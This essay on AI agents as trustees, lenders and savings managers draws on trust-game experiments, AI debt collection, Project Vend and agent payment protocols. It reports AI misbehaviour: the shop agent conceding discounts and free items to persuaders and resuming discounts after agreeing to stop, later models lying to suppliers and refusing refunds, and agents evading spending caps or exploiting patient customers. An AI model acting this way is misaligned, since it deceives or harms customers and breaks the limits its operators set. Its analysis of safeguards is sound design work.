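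The last row is better evidence about the description itself. With a continuation probability of 0.85, the maximiser opened every game by cooperating, yet people opened cooperatively with it less often than with other people. They also cooperated less with the imitator, so much of that gap may come from playing a machine rather than a person. Blonski and colleagues report a significant difference between the two algorithms only at the lower probabilities. Over all rounds at 0.85, people cooperated slightly more with the maximiser (54%) than with the imitator (50%).

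None of these studies changed only the AI's stated objective while keeping its behaviour the same, so the effect of the statement alone remains largely unmeasured.

### From the prisoner's dilemma to the trust game

The size of these effects probably doesn't carry over to trust games. In the prisoner's dilemma either player can exploit the other, and at 0.85 participants averaged 87 points a round while the maximiser averaged 56. Some of what looks like distrust was therefore opportunism. In a trust game, the investor can't exploit the trustee, because the trustee decides last.

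The length of the relationship should matter in other settings too. In theory, selfish players could have sustained cooperation in this prisoner's dilemma whenever the probability of another round was above 0.375. A stricter criterion, which also counts what a player loses by cooperating when the other player doesn't, puts the threshold at about 0.58. The maximiser's opening moves matched the stricter criterion exactly, although it learned from data on human play and was never taught the theory.

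An investor faces a similar risk. Suppose the money triples, the investor sends 20 units a round and the agreed repayment is half. Each honest round gains the investor 10 units, and a betrayal costs them 20, after which they leave. If *p* is the chance that the trustee will keep to the agreement throughout, and a trustee that won't keep to it takes the first deposit, investing is worthwhile when:

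*p* × 10/(1 − *d*) ≥ (1 − *p*) × 20

| Continuation probability *d* | Investor's total gain from an honest trustee | Lowest *p* at which investing pays | Does a selfish trustee gain by repaying half? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.40 | 17 | 55% | No |
| 0.55 | 22 | 47% | Barely |
| 0.85 | 67 | 23% | Yes |

If the investor learns that the trustee is selfish, *p* falls to nearly zero in the top row but may rise in the bottom one. A customer who is told "This agent maximises our profit" has reason to trust it less with her last deposit but more with an early one. To use this information, the woman with the $200 also needs to know how long the company expects her to stay, which may be shorter than she expects.

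A statement about the objective can have even larger effects, if investors believe it, when both players know when the game will end. A selfish trustee's reputation then depends on investors thinking there is a small chance it is honest. If it convinced them it was selfish, they would send nothing, even in the first round. A company with such an agent therefore has good reason to say nothing about the agent's objective or to describe it vaguely.

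An agent that equalises earnings would benefit from telling people its rule. Cautious investors who got little back would then know that a larger deposit brings a better return, instead of suspecting that the agent was cheating them.

Disclosure helps the investor in a different way if the agent maximises the two sides' combined earnings. An informed investor can demand almost everything back in exchange for making the next deposit, but can't count on any repayment in the last round. In this case, an agent that says "we maximise total welfare" promises the investor less than one that says "we keep earnings equal", even though the first statement sounds more generous.

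### Whether hiding the AI is justified

People sometimes earn less because they know their partner is an AI. In the stag hunt, another of the games Dvorak and colleagues used, both players earn 8 units if both cooperate, but a player who defects against a cooperator earns only 5. ChatGPT always cooperated, so cooperating with it was the best choice. Yet fewer people cooperated with ChatGPT (70%) than with a person (76%).

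A simple correction may not help. Ishowo-Oloko and colleagues told another 190 participants that, according to the data, people do better if they treat the bot like a human. These participants cooperated no more than those who hadn't received the advice.

Ishowo-Oloko and colleagues consider whether society might let machines pass as human where this improves cooperation. They compare this to orchestras that hold auditions behind a screen, where juries agree not to know something that might bias them. A machine can't ask each person for permission without revealing that it is a machine, so people would have to agree to a general policy beforehand. The researchers acknowledge that the comparison is imperfect, because a screen makes an audition fairer as well as more efficient, while letting a machine pass as human may fail to respect the people it deals with.

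The argument for hiding the AI has a more practical weakness. It treats extra cooperation as a benefit, but whether people benefit depends on what the AI does with their trust. In Dvorak and colleagues' trust game, ChatGPT repaid little, and investors' expected earnings fell when it was randomly chosen to decide for the trustee. The investors who refused to send it money were right, even if they had no evidence for their suspicion. Dvorak and colleagues recommend measures that raise public trust, such as rigorous independent testing. Testing is a good idea, but if it had shown how little that version of ChatGPT repaid, it should have lowered trust further.

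Hiding an AI can also harm people who have nothing to do with it. In the first study by Jiang and colleagues, investors began with fairly accurate expectations of human trustees. By the last round, they expected human trustees to return 13.7 points when the actual figure was 9.7, because they had mistaken the AI's generosity for that of humans. Selfish trustees benefited from this mistake at the investors' expense.

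Secrecy would be hard to maintain as well. The 647 people who tried to identify ChatGPT's decisions mostly failed when they saw only the decisions, but they beat chance in four of the five games when they also saw its written reasons. That version was from January 2023, and newer models may be harder to recognise. Still, a savings agent writes to the same customers for years, and if they found out that the company had hidden its use of AI, they might doubt everything else it had told them.

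It seems clear that a company should tell customers when its savings agent is an AI. Their early reluctance is a drawback, but a label lets them learn from experience, as participants in the experiment by Jiang and colleagues did within ten rounds. Most people who open an account with an AI savings app will know it is an AI anyway. The company is much more likely to hide the agent's objective.

### Making the statement believable

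The labels in that experiment worked partly because all the AI trustees ran on the same generous model. Five other leading models behaved much the same under the same instructions, but companies can give their agents different instructions. If half of the AI trustees had returned 19 points and the other half nothing, the average would have been 9.5, less than the 10 an investor put in. Investors who knew only that a trustee was an AI would have done better to avoid all the AI trustees, and the generous ones would have lost business because of the selfish ones. A company with a good agent therefore needs customers to be able to tell it apart from other AI agents as well as from people.

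Promises alone are a weak way to tell people about an AI's objective. In the groups without AI, human trustees promised a repayment in about 60% of their messages and often broke these promises, especially in later rounds. Investors believed them at first but learned not to. When labels let investors track the AI trustees separately, investors came to believe the AI's promises and to discount people's. The promises became informative because investors could compare them with what the trustees returned.

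The woman with the $200 can't make that comparison, because she doesn't see what her deposit earned. A company could tell her what share the agent returns, who keeps the rest, and whether the share changes when a customer is about to leave. She could check the stated share every month while she remained a customer, but only if the company also showed her what each deposit grew to. Her last repayment would arrive too late to affect her decision, so she would also need an independent record of what the agent had paid customers who had already left.

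## When the AI lends and people may not repay

So far the woman with the $200 has given the agent money and waited for it to repay her. If she borrows from the agent instead, the agent is the investor and she is the trustee, who can repay the money or keep it. The agent's earnings then depend on how much people repay a machine that has already been generous to them.

### Repaying a person and repaying an AI

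People often cooperate less with machines than with each other. They may be protecting themselves from a machine they expect to be selfish, or taking advantage of one they expect to cooperate. In *Algorithm exploitation*, Karpus, Krüger and colleagues (2021) ran nine experiments with nearly 2,000 people to distinguish between these explanations.

In a trust game, 403 Americans played once, for two cents a point. If the lender refused to lend, both players got 30 points. If the lender lent, the borrower could repay, giving each player 70 points, or keep everything, getting 100 and leaving the lender with nothing. Some people played with another person and the rest with an AI that cooperated as often as people did.

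79% of borrowers expected a human lender to cooperate, and 83% expected the AI to. But 75% repaid a person, and only 34% repaid the AI. Borrowers already had the loan when they decided whether to repay, so they can't have kept the money to protect themselves.

Lending gains the lender points on average only if more than three in seven borrowers, or about 43%, repay. At the rates above, a human lender averages about 53 points and an AI lender about 24, less than the 30 it could have kept. A self-interested AI that knew this would refuse to lend. A gap-minimising AI would also refuse, whatever the repayment rate, because both sides start with the same number of points. A welfare-maximising AI would lend to everyone, since a loan raises the total from 60 points to 140 if the borrower repays and to 100 if not.

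People also cooperated less with the AI in the prisoner's dilemma and in Chicken, a game where each player does best by defecting if the other cooperates. They didn't cooperate less in the stag hunt, where a player who defects against a cooperative partner gets more points than the partner but fewer than by cooperating. If people had mainly wanted to beat the machine, they should have cooperated less there too, so Karpus and colleagues conclude that people were mainly after the extra money.

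Another of the experiments tested how people respond to a pure favour. The partner could take a safe payoff or let the participant decide, which couldn't earn the partner anything extra. The participant then either split the money evenly or took it all. When the favour came from a person, 43% of participants split the money, compared with 22% when it came from an AI. Each figure comes from only about 50 people, but the difference is in the same direction as in the trust game. Those who took everything also reported less guilt if their partner was an AI.

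Karpus and colleagues told some participants in further trust games that the AI earned money for an institution, and people still exploited it. This suggests that people didn't keep the AI's money only because they thought nobody would miss it. In experiments by von Schenk and colleagues, people were more generous to a machine when a person received its earnings. An institution is a more distant beneficiary than a particular person, but most people who borrow from an AI would owe the money to an institution.

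### The United States and Japan

In 2025, Karpus, Shirai and colleagues, in *Human cooperation with artificial agents varies across countries*, repeated two of the games with 600 people in Japan and compared them with the earlier American participants. In the trust game, the rates were:

| Country | Lent to a person | Lent to an AI | Repaid a person | Repaid an AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 74% | 78% | 75% | 34% |
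| Japan | 68% | 79% | 66% | 56% |

The Japanese participants repaid the AI 56% of the time, significantly more often than the Americans did. At that rate, an AI lender would average 39 points and gain by lending. In the prisoner's dilemma, people in Japan cooperated with other people 41% of the time and with AI 42% of the time.

In the trust game, people in Japan still repaid the AI ten percentage points less often than they repaid a person, so the researchers go a little too far when they describe the exploitation of AI as absent in Japan. The difference wasn't statistically significant, but across the two games the study had only a 23% chance of detecting an effect of the size it observed. The evidence that the gap is smaller in Japan is much better than the evidence that there is no gap.

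Guilt may explain why the countries differ, since people who expect to feel guilty about keeping an AI's money would probably be less likely to keep it. After each game, participants rated their feelings from 0 to 6. Among those who had exploited a cooperative AI, guilt averaged 2.5 in Japan and 0.7 in the United States. Americans who had exploited a person averaged 1.5, while Japanese participants felt about as guilty about exploiting a person as an AI.

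But people gave these ratings after the decision, and only if they had exploited their partner, so the averages leave out anyone whose guilt was strong enough to make them repay. Karpus and colleagues accept that the link is only a correlation and suggest other possible causes, such as a greater concern for reputation in Japan or a greater tendency to think of the person behind the machine.

### Late borrowers and AI callers

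Defaulting on a loan is quite different from keeping a stranger's $1.40. *How Good is AI at Twisting Arms?* (Choi, Huang and colleagues, 2025) studied real debts at a large Chinese online lender, where both people and AI phoned borrowers who had missed a payment. The callers collected debts but didn't decide who could borrow, how much or at what interest rate, so the study can't show how people would treat an AI that made those decisions.

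The AI callers, used on cases from 2021 and 2022, were also simple by current standards. They spoke in an obviously synthetic voice, sorted each reply into one of seven categories and answered from a script.

The company randomly split 147,424 borrowers who were late for the second time and owed more than 300 yuan (about $42) into two equal groups. AI called the first group from the second to the fifth day after the due date, and people called them after that. Only people called the second group.

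For smaller debts, Choi and colleagues used a company rule as a natural experiment. AI callers permanently kept nearly all debts of 300 yuan or less, while people took over larger ones by the sixth day. Borrowers who owe 299 yuan should be much like those who owe 301, so a jump in repayment at the cut-off is probably due to the change of caller. Most debts just above the cut-off also started with AI callers, so the comparison understates the difference between AI and human callers in the first few days.

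The figures below are the share of the overdue amount that the company had collected, including late fees and slightly discounted for delay.

| Days after the due date | Near the cut-off: AI throughout | Near the cut-off: people by day 6 | Random assignment: AI, then people | Random assignment: people only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 16.8% | 20.6% | 18.0% | 26.8% |
| 5 | 41.8% | 46.8% | 38.9% | 51.0% |
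| 10 | 58.1% | 65.8% | 61.2% | 63.5% |
| 30 | 73.3% | 82.4% | 73.4% | 74.1% |
| 360 | 82.8% | 87.5% | 80.2% | 80.9% |

After a year, permanent AI callers were still almost five percentage points behind human callers. In the randomised group, human callers took over after four days of AI calls and closed most of the gap within days, but 0.7 percentage points remained a year later. That loss is small, but it is surprising because humans had made the calls for almost the whole year.

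Borrowers whom the AI had called first were also more likely to miss later payments. They missed the next payment 62.7% of the time, compared with 60.4% for the others, and a smaller difference remained at the twelfth payment. A lender that depends on repeat business should probably worry about this more than about the original debt.

The lasting damage may come from the AI or just from a bad first call. When a person made the first call on a weekend, or an inexperienced person made it, the company also collected less at first but caught up within days, which suggests that the AI calls did something worse. However, even the inexperienced people collected far more than the AI, so Choi and colleagues can't rule out that an equally ineffective human caller would have done the same harm.

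Collecting more also does not always mean treating borrowers better. Until April 2022, human callers were much more likely than the AI to call a borrower's "emergency contacts", usually parents or colleagues, in the first few days. The company then barred both humans and the AI from calling these contacts before the fifth day, and the AI's shortfall by day four fell from 13.3 percentage points to 9.4. Some of the human advantage apparently came from embarrassing borrowers in front of people they knew. Human callers also cost more, and net of their pay, the difference on the small debts was no longer significant after about eight months.

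### Promises to a machine

The AI and human callers both tried to get borrowers to promise to pay. In the first call they answered, 44% of borrowers called by the AI made a promise, compared with 65% of those called by a person.

| | Paid the same day after promising | Paid the same day without promising |
|---|---|---|
| AI caller | 34% | 22% |
| Human caller | 54% | 28% |

A promise to a person was associated with a much larger increase in repayment than a promise to the AI. This was true even though the AI counted only promises to pay that day, while human callers also counted promises to pay by the end of the next day.

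Borrowers chose whether to promise, so this doesn't prove that a promise to a machine binds less. Perhaps people promise the AI just to end the call, while those who promise a person have already decided to pay. The AI was also slower to follow up. When it called back on the same day as a promise, it waited three and a half hours on average, while most human callers waited about an hour and a half. Choi and colleagues estimate that the slower follow-up and the longer gaps between calls might together explain about 3 points of the 8.8 percentage point difference between the AI and human callers on the first day of calls.

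Still, the result fits the American trust games and avoids one of their weaknesses. Borrowers owed the money to the same company whether a person or an AI called, so beliefs about who would receive it can't explain why they treated the callers differently. The difference was whether a person heard the promise. A modern voice model could converse far better than these scripts, but it may have the same problem if borrowers know it is an AI.

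### A shopkeeper that gave in

An AI that controls money also has to cope with people who ask for more of it. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, tested this in 2025 with Project Vend, in which Claude Sonnet 3.7 ran a small shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office. The model chose the stock, set the prices and dealt with customers, mostly Anthropic employees, over a messaging system.

Customers talked it into numerous discount codes, persuaded it to cut prices it had already quoted, and got some items free, including a tungsten cube. One employee questioned offering a 25% staff discount when nearly all the customers were staff. The model agreed and announced that it would stop offering discount codes, but it started again within days. The shop lost money. Anthropic suggested that the model's training as a helpful assistant made it too willing to agree to requests.

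Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025) reports that newer models, Claude Sonnet 4 and then 4.5, took over the shop in the next phase. They could now always see what each item had cost, could collect payment before ordering, and had to check prices and delivery times before making an offer. Weeks with losses became rare.

Anthropic also added a second agent as chief executive, partly to stop the giveaways. Discounts fell by about 80% and free items by half. But the chief executive approved about eight times as many requests for leniency as it refused, tripled the number of refunds and doubled store credits. It ran on the same model as the shopkeeper, and Anthropic found that it shared many of its weaknesses. The required checks seem to have helped more than the chief executive did.

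Determined customers could still get the agent to give things away. When *Wall Street Journal* reporters ran the shop in their newsroom, they persuaded it to part with a PlayStation 5, a live fish and the rest of its stock for free, according to PYMNTS's *The AI Curiosity Shop Stocks Fish, Wine and Hard Lessons* (2026). The reporters were trying to break the system, so they are a harsher test than ordinary borrowers. But a lender will also attract people who try every excuse, because any excuse that works saves them money.

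In the simulated vending business, some more recent models have had the opposite problem, lying to suppliers and refusing refunds. *AI Will Make a Perfect CEO One Day* (Novak, 2026) relays the testers' account of how the two problems are connected. Before releasing Claude Opus 4.8, Anthropic dropped training that "focused on business skills and robustness against adversarial agents". The model was honest but fell for scams. The testers think the dropped training had contributed to earlier versions' dishonesty. Claude Opus 5 later resisted the scammers but, like those earlier versions, it lied. A lender needs a model that can refuse a request without deceiving anyone, and general training for toughness may not produce one.

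### Three lending rules over ten rounds

Conditional generosity is one way to avoid both problems. It means giving when the other side has behaved well, stopping when it hasn't, and resuming once it behaves well again. Its advantages are clearest in comparison with two simpler rules.

Suppose an AI can lend 20 units in each of ten rounds. The borrower turns each loan into 60 units and owes 30. If the borrower repays, the lender gains 10 and the borrower gains 30. If the borrower keeps the money, the lender loses 20 and the borrower gains 60. With no loan, neither gains anything. The AI could lend in every round whatever happens, stop for good after one missed repayment, or stop for two rounds after a missed repayment and then lend again. The borrower knows which of these rules the AI follows.

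The table gives the lender's total gain, followed by the borrower's.

| Lender's rule | Always repays | Repays only when it pays to | Always repays, but loses the money in round 3 | Never repays |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always lends | 100 / 300 | −200 / 600 | 70 / 270 | −200 / 600 |
| Stops for good | 100 / 300 | 70 / 330 | 0 / 60 | −20 / 60 |
| Suspends for two rounds | 100 / 300 | 70 / 330 | 50 / 210 | −80 / 240 |

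An opportunist who repays only when it is profitable keeps every loan from the lender that always lends. With either of the other lenders, the same borrower repays nine times and keeps the last loan. A two-round suspension is enough to deter earlier defaults because the borrower gains an extra 30 units by keeping the money but loses two rounds of credit, worth 30 each. With a one-round suspension, the opportunist would lose nothing by defaulting in the early rounds.

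The brief suspension therefore deters the opportunist as well as permanent exclusion does, and it keeps the unlucky borrower as a customer. But it gives a borrower who never repays four loans instead of one. Compared with permanent exclusion, it earns the lender 50 more from each unlucky borrower and loses 60 more on each borrower who never repays, so it is more profitable if the unlucky outnumber those who never repay by more than six to five. Permanent exclusion after a second default would cut the loss on a borrower who never repays from 80 to 40, without changing the other results in the table.

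Forgiveness also requires borrowers to care more about the future. If the game has no fixed end and *d* is the chance of another round, permanent exclusion deters the opportunist when *d* is at least 0.5. A two-round suspension does so only when *d* + *d*² is at least 1, so *d* must be about 0.62 or more.

Ordinary loans are harder to protect this way because borrowers profit far less from them. Suppose a loan of $100 lets someone earn $110, of which they owe $105. They gain $105 by not repaying but only $5 from each further loan, so a suspension would have to last more than 21 rounds to deter them. Real lenders rely on credit records and courts for the same reason that real savers do.

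The choice of rule also depends on the lender's objective. Repayment doesn't change the combined total, so an AI that maximised that total would keep lending to the opportunist, at least until its own money ran out. The AI that divided a common pool could exhaust it, and it used exclusions of one to five rounds.

An AI lender has more reason to make future credit conditional on repayment when borrowers feel little guilt towards a machine. Karpus and colleagues warn that people may exploit AI more readily if companies and lawmakers announce that it will always be benevolent. An AI lender would therefore do better to tell borrowers the conditions for further credit.

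### Borrowers who could not pay

In the ten-round game, the suspension's only purpose is to stop opportunists from claiming bad luck, since the lender can't tell them apart from unlucky borrowers. It doesn't change the unlucky borrower's behaviour, because they would have repaid if they could. That borrower loses 60 units through the suspension, and the lender loses 20.

Bad luck also becomes common over a long relationship, so a lender that never forgives a loss will eventually turn away almost all its honest customers. If borrowers who are willing to repay have a 10% chance of losing the money in any round, about 65% of them will have a loss within ten rounds. The lender then earns an average of 70 units from each if it always lends, about 60 if it suspends credit for two rounds after a loss, and about 46 if it stops lending for good.

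The Chinese lender's scripts show how harshly a collector can treat people in this position. When borrowers said they had no money, the AI could tell them to borrow from family or friends. If they said they were in hospital, it could say it was sorry and ask whether they could repay now. It could extend the deadline only to the end of the day. After 90 days the company reported borrowers to credit agencies and refused to lend to them again, which could also make it harder to book a hotel without a deposit. Only the most severe penalty, a court blacklist that bars people from air travel and buying property, required the lender to prove that the borrower had the money.

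The company did make some allowance for hardship, since it could waive late charges for borrowers more than ten days behind. Choi and colleagues don't compare borrowers who couldn't pay with those who wouldn't, so their results can't show whether pressing harder on those who couldn't pay recovered any money or pushed them to borrow elsewhere.

An extension may work better than a suspension. Suppose that when a borrower misses a repayment, the AI carries the 30 units over to the next round and lends again, but stops for good if the borrower doesn't then pay the full 60. The borrower who loses the money in round three pays off the debt in round four and keeps nothing that round. Over ten rounds they gain 240 and the lender gains 100, compared with 210 and 50 under the suspension. A borrower who never repays gets only two loans. But the opportunist asks for an extension in round nine and keeps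 the money in both of the last rounds, which leaves the lender with 40, compared with 70 under the suspension.

The extension would be harsh if the borrower needed some of round four's money to live on, so a real lender would have to spread the debt over several payments. It could also ask for evidence of illness or a lost job and give genuine cases more time. But that would require the AI to judge excuses, and Project Vend's shopkeeper was bad at this even with a second agent checking its decisions. Giving every borrower one extension without asking why seems safer until a model has shown it can do better.

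## Setting the objective and its limits in a deployment

In most of the experiments the money triples, so the investor's stake is only a third of what the trustee divides. In a real savings account the stake is nearly the whole balance, so some objectives are much more dangerous there than they appear in the experiments.

Suppose the woman who puts aside $200 a month has saved $1,000, which is all the money she has. She leaves it with the finance company's agent for a year and the agent earns 5%, so there is $1,050 to divide.

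| What the agent aims for | She gets | The company keeps |
|---|---|---|
| Equal total holdings | $525 | $525 |
| Equal gains | $1,025 | $25 |
| The most for her | $1,050 | $0 |
| The largest sum for both | Any amount | The rest |
| The most for the company, if she is very likely to stay | Just over $1,000 | Just under $50 |
| The most for the company, otherwise | $0 | $1,050 |

People who ask for an AI that "keeps things equal" probably have the second row in mind. An AI programmed with the first would take $475 from someone with no other savings. That row assumes the company starts with nothing, and a different starting point would change the answer. The self-interested agent returns her money only if the chance that she renews for another year, *d*, is at least 1/1.05, or about 0.95, which means the company must expect her to stay for at least 21 years.

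The worst rows are bad because the objective governs her $1,000 as well as the $50 gain. A designer can prevent this with a fixed rule that the $1,000 goes back to her, so the objective governs only the gain. She then gets between $1,000 and $1,050 whatever the objective is, so a badly chosen or badly trained one costs her at most $50.

The rule also makes it easier to keep a selfish company honest. Suppose the company has agreed to pay her half of each year's $50 gain and keep the other $25. If it could seize the whole $1,050, it would earn at least as much by being honest only when 25/(1 − *d*) is at least 1,050. That requires a *d* of about 0.976, which means the arrangement must be expected to last about 42 years on average. If it can seize only the $50 gain, *d* need only be 0.5, or two years on average.

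The rule is still needed when the agent has been trained to count only the customer's welfare, even though such an agent would return everything anyway. A small error in a weight can make it return nothing instead, and Lu and colleagues found that training in one game carried over only partly to others. A rule in ordinary program code doesn't depend on the training. It does need exceptions, for instance when a court freezes an account, and a person should decide those.

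### Losses and fees

The rule is harder to state when the investments lose money. If the $1,000 shrinks to $900, the company could add $100, as a bank would have to with a savings account, or return the $900 and let the customer bear the loss, as an investment fund does. She can check whether the company kept a guarantee by seeing whether she gets $1,000 back. But a company that makes $25 a year from her needs four years without another loss to recover the $100, and the guarantee is worth little if the company goes bankrupt. Without a guarantee, she needs an independent record of her balance, since the agent could report a loss that never happened.

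The treatment of losses also affects how much risk the agent takes. Suppose it can either earn a safe 5% on $1,000 or take a gamble that turns the $1,000 into $1,200 or $800 with equal probability.

| What the company takes | Its average income, safe choice | Its average income, gamble | Her average gain, gamble |
|---|---|---|---|
| Half of any gain, no share of losses | $25 | $50 | −$50 |
| Half of any gain, all losses | $25 | −$50 | $50 |
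| Half of gains and half of losses | $25 | $0 | $0 |
| A flat fee of $20 | $20 | $20 | −$20 |
| A flat fee of $20, only out of gains | $20 | $10 | −$10 |

On the terms in the top row, an agent that maximises the company's earnings will gamble with her savings. She loses $50 on average, even if the agent returns everything left of her deposit. Sharing losses removes the incentive to gamble, provided the company sets money aside to pay its half. For a customer with no other savings, I would prefer the terms in the bottom row, although they give the company little reason to look for returns above $20.

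Fees can defeat the rule. If the agent can set its own charges, it can return "the deposit and all gains, less charges" by applying a $500 exit charge and sending her $550. A fee for each trade is less obvious, but 50 trades at $1 each would use up the year's gain. The company should fix the list of fees before she deposits, keep it out of the agent's control, and take fees only from gains. It will probably charge more in good years to make up for the bad ones, but she can see that price in advance.

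### The principal and the amount owed

The next step is to decide whom the agent acts for, because every later setting depends on that. One argument for choosing the customer is that she relies on the agent and can't see what it does. But the company pays for the agent, and an agent that openly works for a seller deceives nobody. The designer shouldn't leave the question open, because the answer can then change after launch.

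ChatGPT Wallet lets OpenAI's agents pay merchants for a user. Wagman (2026), in *Your AI agent has a wallet. Who answers for its decisions?*, notes that OpenAI takes no cut of these purchases at launch. If a platform later earns fees or sells advertising to merchants, its agent will have a conflict of interest that the user can't see. A company's records should therefore show who pays it for each transaction and when its instructions to the agent changed. If the agent is serving the platform instead of the user, it will tend to choose, among similar investments, the ones that pay the platform higher commissions.

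The amount owed on an account without a guarantee is the deposit, plus or minus the investment result, less the listed fees. A program should calculate it, and the agent should have no power to lower it. Some discretion would let the agent waive a fee for a customer in trouble, but customers can abuse that, as Anthropic's shopkeeper shows. A sensible compromise is to let the agent change the amount only in the customer's favour and only by a few dollars. Warning signs in the records include payouts that don't match the formula, unexplained "adjustments", and fees added after the deposit.

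### An objective for the remaining $50

Earning the $50 and dividing it are separate decisions, and an objective can suit one but not the other. Maximising the plain sum gives the agent a reason to earn 5% rather than 3%, but no basis for choosing how to divide the money. An agent that only minimises the gap in gains will divide the money evenly but has no reason to earn any. If a formula fixes the division beforehand, the agent needs an objective only for investing.

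Giving the customer the whole gain, minus a flat fee, is the easiest division to check, but the company then earns the same whether the agent invests well or badly. An equal split gives the company a stake in the result, but also a reason to take risks unless it shares the losses. A company that keeps most of the gain can argue that customers are free to compare it with competitors, but this is fair only if customers can see what share they are getting.

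Before release, the designer should run the last-round tests on the agent. After release, the company can compare the share of the gain that different customers receive. If patient customers get 30% and those who once threatened to leave get 60%, the agent has learned to exploit patient customers, whatever its stated objective.

### The horizon and the closing terms

An instruction to maximise earnings must cover a set period, and the end of that period can work like the last round of a repeated game. If a company judges an agent on each quarter's profit, the agent has a reason to hold back repayments at the end of every quarter, even from customers who plan to stay for years. It is better to judge the agent on profit over the whole customer relationship, but that period also ends when the customer closes her account.

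It is safer to leave the agent no decision to make when an account closes than to hide the closing date from it. Hiding the date is easy, but the agent may be able to guess it from the customer's spending. Escrow removes the decision because an independent custodian holds the money and releases it on agreed terms. The agent can tell the custodian what to buy and sell, but can't withdraw anything. When the woman closes her account, the custodian applies the formula and sends her $1,025 and the company $25.

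Escrow costs money, adds another party that could fail, and doesn't show whether the agent invested well. It would be cheaper for the custodian to hold only the company's own money until the customer has received hers, but the sum held has to be larger than whatever the company could take. Holding the company's $25 wouldn't be enough. The company could gain $25 by keeping the customer's half of the profit, so losing its own $25 would only cancel that gain, and would do almost nothing to protect her $1,000.

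An auditor can look for failures by comparing customers who left with customers who stayed and held the same deposit over the same months. Lower payouts to those who left would be strong evidence of a problem, as would slow withdrawals or charges that only departing customers pay.

### Caps on exposure

If the woman keeps $300 of her $1,000 in an account that pays no interest, she gives up $15 a year and can't lose everything to the agent. For most people with no other savings, that seems a good bargain.

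A cap also protects unusually large deposits. Suppose the fixed rule secures her deposit, the company keeps $25 a year from her usual $1,000, and *d* is 0.9. Its future profits from her are worth $225 on average. If the company kept her half of the gain on a single larger deposit, it would make an extra 2.5% of that deposit, which is more than $225 when the deposit is above $9,000. But lowering the limit on all deposits wouldn't make the company more honest, because its future profits would fall in proportion.

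Payment systems for AI agents already have caps of this kind. The Agent Payments Protocol (AP2), a technical standard announced by Google for purchases by agents, uses mandates, which are digitally signed records of what a user has authorised. According to AP2's *Payment Mandate*, a mandate can limit the size of a payment, the total budget and the merchants who may receive money, and can set conditions for reusing it. For a savings agent, the equivalent of an approved merchant would be the customer's own bank account.

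AP2's *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)* describes how to limit what an agent can buy while the user is away. The user first approves a set of limits on a screen that no language model controls. The agent then puts together a purchase and signs it with its own key, and the merchant and payment companies check the purchase against the limits. They must do this with deterministic code, which always gives the same answer to the same input, so the agent can't persuade them to ignore a limit. The protocol recommends that the user's authorisation, called a mandate, expire as soon as the task allows. It also forbids the agent from presenting another open mandate until it has received a rejection of the previous one, which prevents it from approving several purchases on a single authorisation.

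ChatGPT Wallet relies on the user's approval. OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT Wallet* (2026) says that agents pay without access to the card details and that every purchase requires a security check. Steele's *OpenAI rolls out ChatGPT Wallet to let Dots AI agents make purchases* (2026) explains that users review the items and the total, choose a card, and approve the payment with something like a fingerprint. OpenAI expects to let users delegate more over time.

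Wagman argues that this safeguard won't last and shouldn't, because an agent that needs approval for every purchase only makes checkout faster. This argument seems too hasty for large or irreversible payments, where approval may be worth a few seconds of the user's time. But if a savings agent trades every day, a customer who has to approve every trade would soon do so without reading the requests. She could instead approve only exceptions, such as a payment to a new account or an investment above a set size.

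A cap has to cover the money an agent can access as well as the money it is supposed to spend. PYMNTS's *Panel Weighs Who Pays When AI Agents Exceed Consumers’ Instructions* (2026) warns that an agent sent to buy one thing may be able to access more of the shopper's bank balance than it needs. A separate account holding only the authorised sum would solve this. The records of an agent trying to spend beyond its cap would show clusters of payments just below the limit, large transactions split into small ones, and frequent requests to raise the limit.

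### Missed payments

The terms also need to cover missed payments by either side. If the company fails to pay the customer on time, the agent should stop taking deposits and a person should take over the case. Otherwise the agent could use new customers' money to hide the shortfall.

Suppose the woman borrows $200 from the company against her $1,000 and misses the due date. Taking the $200 from her balance at once is simple and keeps her from putting off repayment with one excuse after another, but she may need that money for rent. Since the company can recover the debt from her savings whenever it likes, waiting a month costs it only about 83 cents in interest at 5%. One automatic extension is therefore much easier to justify for her than for a borrower who has put up no security. After that, the agent should take only the debt and any listed charge.

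If an agent is too harsh, the records will show that it took money before an extension ended or took more than the customer owed. If it is too soft, they will show that it repeatedly granted extensions to the same few customers. The company should also count unanswered refund requests, because an agent can keep money by ignoring people.

### Insurance and bonuses

Measures outside the agent can also protect the company or its customers. Bohnet, Herrmann and colleagues (2017), in *Improving Outcomes in the Trust Game*, compared two kinds of protection in an experiment with 606 students in Oman, the United States and Vietnam. If the investor refused to trust the trustee, each player got 10 points. If the investor trusted, the trustee could share, which gave each player 15, or take 25 and leave the investor with 5.

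Before deciding whether to trust, some investors could add 5 points to any one of these payoffs. They could insure themselves by adding the points to their own payoff after a betrayal, which brought it back to 10. They could also offer the trustee a bonus for sharing, which raised the trustee's payoff to 20, though taking everything still earned the trustee more. About a fifth of investors put the points somewhere that made little sense, and these investors are not included in the table.

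| | Insurance | Bonus |
|---|---|---|
| Investors who chose it | 68% | 32% |
| Of those, how many then trusted | 87% | 85% |
| Trustees who shared | 14% | 46% |
| Investor's average points after trusting | 10.7 | 9.6 |

The bonus tripled the rate of sharing, but investors who used it did worse on average than if they had trusted no one. At these payoffs, the bonus would have beaten the insurance only if more than 57% of trustees had shared. Vietnam may be an exception. The paper gives two sharing rates for trustees offered a bonus there, 32% and 58%, and only 58% fits the overall average. At that rate, the bonus did slightly better than the insurance, but only about 12 trustees were involved.

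Bohnet and colleagues also randomly assigned the insurance or the bonus to other pairs. Trustees shared 48% of the time with a random bonus, almost the same as with a chosen one, so they seem to have responded more to the money than to the gesture. With random insurance, they shared 26% of the time, compared with 14% when it was chosen, but the difference came entirely from Oman and the evidence for it is weak.

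The study didn't test for inequity aversion, but Fehr and Schmidt's formula predicts the main result fairly well. In the original game, a trustee shares only if β, the weight on their dislike of being ahead, is at least 0.5. Insurance raises this threshold to 0.67 because betrayal leaves a smaller gap between the players, and the bonus lowers it to 0.33. With the distribution of β that Fehr and Schmidt assumed, no trustees would share under insurance and 40% would share under the bonus.

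An AI trustee could respond the same way. If an insurer would replace the woman's $1,000, an agent that counts the insurer's payment among her earnings would calculate that keeping her deposit does little harm. The designer should exclude such payments from the calculation, and the insurer should be able to reclaim the money from the company. A purely self-interested agent would ignore the 5-point bonus, since it gains 10 by betraying. The bonus would have to exceed what the agent could take to change its behaviour, which is affordable for a $50 gain but not for a $1,000 deposit.

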